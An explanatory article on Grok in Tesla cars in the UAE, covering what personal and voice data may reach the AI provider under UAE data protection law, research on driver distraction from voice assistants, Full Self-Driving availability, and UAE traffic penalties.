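Tesla lists phone contacts, messages and calendar entries among the data that the car itself processes by default. Tesla's privacy notice predates Grok's calling function by about five months, so it doesn't contain the promise about contacts and the AI provider. In April 2026, the company's American support page didn't contain that promise either.

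The promise is technically plausible, because the model only has to pass the spoken name to the car, which can then search the address book and dial. SpaceXSI still receives the name "Mariam", because the driver said it aloud.

Contact data is harder to keep in the car when the driver has two contacts named Mariam. If Grok asks aloud whether the driver means Mariam Hassan or Mariam from the office, the model has probably received both entries. Tesla could avoid sending them by having the car show the choice on its screen. An owner can check by saving two contacts with the same first name and asking Grok to call one of them. If Grok says a surname that the driver never mentioned, that would be a strong sign that some contact data leaves the car.

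### Guest mode, accounts and training

A guest doesn't give Grok a name or an email address, but also has fewer controls. xAI says it may keep logged-out users' conversations "on an anonymous basis", and that in some regions outside the European Union and the United Kingdom these users cannot opt out of model training. It does not list the regions, so a guest in the UAE may have no way to keep a conversation out of the training data, and has no account from which to delete it.

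xAI also wrote that it does not retain a logged-out user's data "for their use" after the session. This means that the guest can't return to the conversation. It doesn't mean that the company has erased it.

A signed-in user can turn off "Improve the model" in the Grok phone app, under "Settings" and "Data Controls". xAI then leaves new conversations out of training, but it may still use any feedback the user gives on answers. The setting should also cover conversations in the car if they belong to the same account, though neither company has confirmed this. The app's Private Chat also keeps conversations out of training, but it is unclear whether cars have it.

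More recent wording, from the July 2026 policy, is vaguer about training. According to ConductAtlas, the policy allowed the company to use data to "develop and improve" its service and to conduct research. That passage is broad enough to allow training, though it doesn't mention it.

These controls come with a record tied to a person. The company collects Grok's conversation history, among other data, as ConductAtlas noted. In a family car, several people's questions may end up in one person's history and appear on that person's phone. The phone may also show Grok notifications, which Tesla's app has supported, along with Grok log-in, since July 2025, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla App 4.46.6 Release Notes*.

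People who mainly want to keep their data out of training are probably better off with an account, while guest mode is better for those more concerned with keeping their name out of the records. An account under a separate email address offers some of both protections.

### How anonymous a voice can be

The UAE's personal data law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, sets a much stricter standard for anonymity than Tesla's promise does. Its official English text, *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), defines anonymisation as making it impossible to identify a person in any way. If someone could still identify the person with additional information stored elsewhere, the data is only pseudonymised. The law lists voice, name and geographical location among the details that can identify someone.

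Tesla's promise is that conversations are anonymous *to Tesla*. It could be completely true while SpaceXSI holds a recording that identifies the driver.

Suppose a guest in Dubai asks Grok for directions home to a villa on Monday, tells it to call "my wife Mariam" on Wednesday, and asks for the opening hours of a dialysis clinic on Friday. He never gives his own name, but a villa usually houses one family, and his voice and the mention of a wife point to one man in it. The question about the clinic suggests something about his health, and health data is sensitive data under the law.

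SpaceXSI could draw this conclusion only if it could tell that the three requests came from the same car or person. An identifier that persists between guest sessions, such as a device number, would make that easy. Neither company has said whether guest mode uses one. Without one, each session is much harder to attribute, though the request for directions still contains a home address.

Even without an address, a recording can identify the speaker, because friends would recognise the voice and software could compare it with a recording from a named account. The law counts data as biometric when it results from technical processing that allows identification, so a voiceprint would qualify but an ordinary sound file probably would not. There is no evidence that SpaceXSI makes voiceprints, and xAI told European users that it does not aim to collect biometric scans.

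According to ConductAtlas, the company asks users in its privacy policy to leave personal information out of their requests. That is difficult when they use the assistant to navigate home or call relatives.

Tesla's promise that conversations are "anonymous to Tesla" would also protect drivers less if Tesla and SpaceX merged, which their representatives were still discussing in December 2026. The merged group would hold both the car registrations and the conversations, though it could keep the two sets of records separate.

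### Passengers and consent

The microphones pick up passengers who may not know that Grok is on. UAE law generally prohibits processing personal data without the person's consent. Consent requires a clear statement or action, and people must be able to withdraw it easily. The company that controls the data must be able to prove that they consented.

SpaceXSI could argue that a driver consents by starting Grok, although pressing a button may not count as clear consent to everything the company does with the recording. It could also rely on an exception for processing necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. Neither argument works well for a passenger chatting in the back seat, or for Mariam, who isn't in the car.

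Separately from Grok, owners can choose to share sound clips of up to a minute with Tesla to improve features such as voice commands, and they are responsible for confirming that everyone in the car agrees. The privacy notice contains no such instruction for Grok. Asking passengers first is sensible in either case, but an owner's word may not be the proof of consent that UAE law requires from a company.

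On a plain reading of the UAE law, SpaceXSI would need the driver's consent to train on a conversation that contains personal data. In Europe, xAI justifies training on users' content by its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require consent, but the UAE law's exceptions to consent include no equivalent. The contract exception also fits poorly, because the company doesn't need to train on a question to answer it.

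xAI's deletion rules also conflict with the UAE law. The rules allow xAI to keep conversations a user has deleted if it has pseudonymised them and separated them from the account. Under Article 5 of the law, a company that no longer needs personal data for its original purpose may keep it only in anonymised form.

### A law without its implementing rules

The law has been in force since 2 January 2022 and applies to companies abroad that process the data of people in the UAE. Omar and Perkins (2026) read it the same way in *Investing In... 2026*. SpaceXSI therefore can't avoid the law by keeping its servers in another country.

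Enforcement is much weaker. The Cabinet was supposed to issue implementing regulations within six months of the law's adoption in September 2021. It had not done so by January 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in UAE*, and Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) reports the same. A search of the official legislation portal on 20 September 2026, around the time of the Grok release, found no such regulations, according to Eduverse's *UAE — Personal Data Protection Law (Federal Decree-Law 45/2021)*.

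Companies have six months from the publication of these regulations to comply, and the Cabinet can extend the period once by a similar length. Eduverse, however, considers the main duties to be in force already. The law leaves fines to a Cabinet decision.

Drivers and passengers can complain to the UAE Data Office, the authority responsible for the law. They can also ask a company what data it holds and, in many cases, demand that it erase the data. A guest may find this difficult, because SpaceXSI would first have to work out which conversations were theirs.

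### Servers outside the country

The servers are probably in the United States, but neither company has named a location for UAE drivers' data. In April 2025, xAI told European users that it processed all their personal information in the United States, where it has its main data centres. SpaceXSI's business terms also allow processing in other countries where the company or its contractors operate.

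UAE law allows companies to transfer personal data to countries that the Data Office has approved as having adequate data protection rules. There seems to be no public report that the office has approved the United States. Without approval, a company can rely on other grounds, including the person's explicit consent, a suitable contract with the recipient, or the need to carry out a contract with the person.

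The last of these grounds looks strong for a simple question, because Grok can't answer until the recording reaches a server, but weaker for storing the recording in America afterwards or using it for training. The law leaves the detailed conditions to the missing regulations.

The UAE's federal data protection law requires a company to explain, before it processes personal data, why it is processing the data, who will receive it and what safeguards apply to transfers. Owners can look for this information on the screen when they first open Grok.

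### The questions from July 2025

A week after Grok appeared in new American Teslas, Mathews (2025) asked in *Fortune* which data xAI would get from the cars. Neither Tesla nor xAI responded to her. Albert Cahn, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told her that it is very hard to anonymise such data so that nobody can re-identify the person.

Tesla has since added a paragraph on Grok to its privacy notice, but not a full list of the data Grok receives. During Wiltshire's British test, Grok could tell him the battery level and tyre pressures, so the model must have received those figures. Mathews cited estimates that a car generates about 25 gigabytes of data an hour. Those readings are a tiny part of that, and nothing indicates that SpaceXSI receives the rest.

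She also asked whether a wake phrase would limit what Grok captures, or whether Grok hears everything once it is opened on the screen. Grok now has a wake phrase, but neither company has published how long the microphone stays open after an answer. Tesla says that it makes no continuous recordings and can't listen live, but this statement is about its own sound detection. A driver can test Grok by finishing a conversation and then talking to a passenger. If Grok reacts, the microphone was still open, but if it stays silent, that is only weak evidence that the microphone was closed.

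At the time, Tesla had not updated its privacy notice to explain how it or xAI might use the conversations. The current notice refers drivers to the AI company's policy, so how the conversations can be used depends largely on SpaceXSI's terms.

Mathews also raised the possibility that investigators could use conversations with Grok, since Tesla has given the authorities other vehicle data. Neither company has addressed this for Grok in cars, but xAI's European addendum lists complying with court orders and lawful requests as a reason for processing data, and UAE law waives the requirement for consent in judicial and security procedures. Investigators would probably find a signed-in driver's conversations much more easily than a guest's.

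## What talking to Grok does to a driver's attention

Researchers distinguish three kinds of distraction: visual (eyes off the road), manual (hands off the wheel) and cognitive (thoughts on something else). Typing a destination on a touchscreen involves all three. A driver can ask Grok for a cooler cabin without looking away from the road or letting go of the wheel, but still has to choose the words, listen to the reply and judge whether Grok understood.

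Speaking the destination removes nearly all of the manual distraction and much of the visual distraction. Drivers still glance at the screen to start an assistant or to check what it has done. Gizmodo's *Tesla Drivers Can Finally Activate Grok Without Looking Down at a Screen* (2026) welcomed the wake phrase because drivers previously had to press a button each time. Cognitive distraction can stay the same or increase. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with smartphone driving modes, in which voice control needed the least visual attention but did not consistently lower drivers' mental load.

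The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recommends that a task take a driver's eyes off the road for no more than two seconds at a time and 12 seconds in total. A car at 120 km/h travels about 67 metres in two seconds. A carmakers' association allows a total of 20 seconds. NHTSA planned separate guidelines for voice systems but has not published any, so researchers apply the screen limits to voice as well. Those limits don't account for the distraction of a driver who looks straight ahead while working out how to reword a question.

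### The Utah experiments

In the 2010s, psychologists at the University of Utah ran a series of studies on this problem for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research foundation linked to the American motoring organisation AAA. *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (2015), the third phase, examined the voice and screen systems of ten new cars. The researchers had already developed a scale of mental workload from tests in a laboratory, a driving simulator and a real car in a residential part of Salt Lake City. According to the foundation, they were surprised that some of the highest scores came from newer voice systems.

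The 2015 research tested ten car models and three types of smartphone at speeds of up to 25 mph (40 km/h), according to Gardner Business Media. It found that drivers stayed distracted for up to 27 seconds after a voice task ended, long enough for a car at 40 km/h to travel about 300 metres. Streetsblog California (2015) reported that the researchers observed 257 drivers and that practice did not remove the effect. A driver who has just dictated a message probably needs some time to take in the traffic again, even if they never looked away from it.

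The researchers advised against using such systems "indiscriminately" while driving, according to the University of Utah. But in an earlier study, *Mental Workload of Common Voice-Based Vehicle Interactions across Six Different Vehicle Systems*, Cooper, Ingebretsen and Strayer (2014) concluded that some tasks on a well-made system may distract no more than listening to the radio.

The 27 seconds therefore can't be applied to Grok. It is an upper figure for 2015 systems, many of which made drivers learn fixed commands. Grok accepts ordinary sentences, which should make requests easier to phrase, but it can also hold much longer conversations than those systems could. Nobody appears to have measured how long distraction lasts after a conversation with a language model.

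### Gemini on the road

The closest evidence for Grok comes from Monk and colleagues' road test of Gemini Live, Google's conversational assistant. They recruited 32 drivers in Maryland and excluded six, partly because of equipment failures. The other 26 drove a Chevrolet on a route that avoided highways and had speed limits up to 45 mph (72 km/h). A small device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every three to five seconds, and drivers pressed a switch worn on one finger when they felt it. People miss more of these vibrations when they are thinking hard about something else. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when drivers looked at the car's screen.

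Each driver followed directions on the screen throughout, with the spoken directions turned off. They also made hands-free calls, asked Gemini single questions and held longer conversations with it. For comparison, they did a deliberately hard task, checking sums while memorising words.

| Task | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen | Average look at the road between glances | Total time looking at the screen |
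|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 10.8 s | 16.5 s |
| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 9.8 s | 13.2 s |
| Gemini, single question | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 3.9 s | 5.6 s |
| Gemini, conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 7.4 s | 10.1 s |
| Sums and words | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 19.1 s | 13.3 s |

Drivers talking to Gemini missed about one in five of the signals they would have noticed while only following directions. Their score was almost the same on a phone call. The hard task produced the longest looks at the road but also the most missed signals, so a driver's gaze can be a poor measure of their attention.

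Monk and colleagues conclude that their results support the safe use of such assistants in cars, which goes somewhat further than their data justify. They describe both kinds of Gemini use as less demanding than the sums, but for single questions the difference in missed signals was not statistically significant. They also acknowledge that the vibration test is poor at separating moderately difficult tasks, so it could have missed a real difference between Gemini and a phone call. Google paid for the study, helped to plan it and employs two of the five authors. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but an independent repeat would be worthwhile.

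The drivers in the experiment all used a voice assistant at least three times a week, and the roads were quiet. Someone new to Grok in Dubai's evening traffic has a harder job. But the drivers in the experiment had to talk when told to, whereas a Grok user can wait for an easy stretch of road.

### ChatGPT in a simulator

A study at Virginia Tech found that a talking assistant may steady a person's driving. For *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) put 40 drivers in a moving simulator. Each drove with no assistant, with one that played scripted lines, and with one based on ChatGPT that could hold a conversation. Drivers' acceleration and lane position varied less with ChatGPT than in the other two conditions. They also liked and trusted it more than the scripted assistant.

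A driver deep in conversation may hold the lane well but still be late to notice a pedestrian. The lane-position results therefore don't contradict the missed vibrations in Maryland, because the two measure different abilities. The ChatGPT assistant also reacted to events on the simulated road with prepared, sympathetic remarks, which Grok is not known to do.

### A command, a correction and a conversation

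Drivers spent the largest share of their time looking at the screen during short commands. Single questions to Gemini took 35 seconds on average, and drivers looked at the screen for 5.6 of those seconds, or 16% of the time, compared with about 8% in longer conversations. Drivers had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini, which probably explains much of the difference. They also looked back at the road for only 3.9 seconds between glances, less than the six seconds that earlier research found was enough to regain awareness of the traffic. A Tesla driver who starts Grok with the wake phrase or the steering wheel button should need fewer glances at the screen.

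A short command takes longer when Grok misunderstands it. Suppose a driver asks for a charger in Al Barsha and Grok adds one in Al Barari. The driver has to notice the mistake, think of a clearer wording, say it and check the screen again. Neither experiment measured corrections separately, but as a rough estimate from the Gemini averages, a second attempt would bring the total time spent looking at the screen to about 11 seconds, and a third to nearly 17, well over NHTSA's limit.

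Such corrections will be fairly common, since Grok failed on nearly a third of the 170 commands in the Canadian test. Speech recognition also makes far more errors in Emirati Arabic than in English, so drivers who speak it may find Grok more distracting than English speakers do. After a second failure, it is sensible to leave the request until the car is parked.

Open-ended conversation poses a different problem because it can last much longer. A driver who talks for 20 minutes notices less for all of that time, compared with half a minute for a question about the weather. In the Maryland test, mental load did not rise as a conversation went on, at least up to 14 exchanges or six minutes, so a long chat seems no harder per minute than a short one.

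### Replacing the screen or adding a companion

The case for voice is strongest where it replaces something the driver would otherwise do by hand. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of Using In-Vehicle Information Systems*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2017) note that many tasks on car screens take the driver's eyes, hands and attention off driving at the same time. Large observational studies of ordinary drivers, reviewed by Monk and colleagues, also support voice, since looking at or handling a device raised the risk of a crash but conversation did not.

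That second finding is odd, because conversation clearly slows reactions in experiments. A 2018 review of such experiments by Caird and colleagues found similar effects whether the other person was on the phone or in the passenger seat. The usual explanation is that drivers on real roads compensate by slowing down, leaving more space or pausing the conversation when the traffic gets difficult. Drivers may do the same with Grok, which they can stop talking to mid-sentence without being rude.

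The opposing argument is that much of what Grok offers, such as conspiracy theories and arguments, doesn't replace anything drivers did on a Tesla's touchscreen. Wiltshire liked the idea of passing hours in traffic with a German lesson, although the lesson itself went wrong. It is fairer to compare such uses with driving in silence or listening to the radio, and a conversation adds mental load compared with silence.

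The mental effort of talking to Grok may sometimes help a driver. Bond and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which drivers who were tired after 80 to 90 minutes at the wheel kept their lane better once they had a verbal task. The drive from Dubai to Abu Dhabi takes about that long in traffic. Talking to Grok on the way home at night might help a bored driver in the same way, but it doesn't make up for a lack of sleep.

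There is fairly good evidence that speaking is safer than tapping, especially for setting a new destination or changing the temperature. The worry about long conversations is reasonable but has much less evidence behind it. Neither Tesla nor Grok's maker appears to have published how long drivers talk to Grok, and the two-minute average in Maryland doesn't show this either, because the researchers asked for those conversations. The crash studies are reassuring, but they cover phone calls and passengers. Drivers could talk much more with an assistant that is available at any time, for as long as they like.

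### With Full Self-Driving on

With Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on, the driver supervises instead of steering, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* warns against becoming complacent. Watching a car drive itself well is monotonous, so talking to Grok could keep the driver awake, but it could also take up attention the driver needs to notice the system's rare mistakes.

The studies of Gemini and ChatGPT can't settle this, because the drivers in both were steering by hand. The risk may well be greater with the system on, because a supervisor can go for many minutes without having to act, while steering gives a driver constant small reminders of what the car is doing. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can detect when they look at a phone, but not when they are thinking about a trivia question while looking at the road.

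Most UAE owners did not face this combination when Grok arrived in September 2026, because Tesla does not appear to have offered the system to them:

- **December 2025:** Musk said that it could "hopefully" come to the UAE the following month, as Varghese reported in *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving feature could launch in the UAE*.
- **February 2026:** supervised trials were under way in Abu Dhabi, according to Khaleej Times' *Tesla self-driving cars begin supervised road trials in Abu Dhabi* (2026).
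- **April 2026:** Tesla's *The Future of Transport* listed nine markets where the system was available, and the UAE was not among them.
- **June 2026:** a Tesla slide still had the UAE among the markets awaiting approval, while the company tested how the system coped with desert roads and heat haze, according to 凤凰网科技's *中国已获批！特斯拉公布FSD全球待审批国家名单* (2026). Later that month, EVwire reported that Tesla was hiring a test driver in Dubai.

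There seem to have been no reports of a public launch of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the UAE by early December. Tesla's monthly price for Full Self-Driving there doesn't show that the supervised system is switched on, because the subscription contract covers both Full Self-Driving Capability and Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

### What UAE traffic law says

*Federal Decree-Law No. (14) of 2024 On Traffic Regulation* (2024), the UAE's current traffic law, has no article on phones or distraction, though it requires everyone to use the road safely. It took effect on 29 March 2025. The law leaves fines for lesser violations to the Cabinet and keeps older resolutions in force until new ones replace them. The penalties for distraction are in a 2017 resolution, which the UAE government still lists among the rules it applies.

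Item 32 in the English version of Abu Dhabi Police's *Ministerial Resolution No. (178) for the year 2017* (2017) covers using a mobile phone while driving in one part and being distracted "by anything" in the other. Each part carries a fine of 800 dirhams (about $218) and four black points on the licence. The resolution doesn't mention hands-free use or assistants built into a car.

Asking Grok for the weather is probably not an offence in itself. Grok runs on the car's system, so the driver isn't using a phone, even if a phone supplies the connection. The wider wording about distraction could still apply if the conversation visibly affects the driving. Khaleej Times quotes a police official in Ras Al Khaimah who said it means being distracted from the road "in any way". The National (2023) gives eating and putting on make-up as examples, both of which occupy the hands. Officials do not seem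 to have said whether talking to an assistant counts.

The legal status of phone calls through Grok is less certain. The UAE government's *Ministerial Resolution of 1997 Issuing the Executive Regulations* (1997) punished drivers for holding a phone in the hand, but the 2017 wording covers using one. The government's website says that talking on a mobile phone at the wheel is prohibited and makes no exception there for hands-free calls, but Gulf News describes the offence as handling a phone to take photos or write messages. A driver who says "call Mariam" and touches nothing doesn't fit the Gulf News description, but the literal wording of the 2017 rule still covers the call.

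Dubai's penalties are stricter. In October 2024 it added a 30-day vehicle impoundment to the penalties for distraction by "a phone or other devices" (The National, 2024). A car's touchscreen could plausibly count as another device, and perhaps a voice assistant could too. Dubai Police recorded 35,527 distracted driving offences in the first eight months of 2023, along with six deaths in accidents involving drivers on phones. The published figures do not separate hand-held phone use from hands-free use.

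Drivers often wait until the car is slow or stationary to start tasks like a conversation with Grok, but this may not help. Abu Dhabi's authorities have asked drivers to do nothing except watch the road, "especially when traffic slows or stops", according to GDN Online.

Under Article 40 of the 2024 law, a driver who is at fault for a death faces imprisonment, a fine of at least 50,000 dirhams, or both. The article does not mention voice assistants, but a court could consider a conversation with Grok when deciding whether the driver was at fault.
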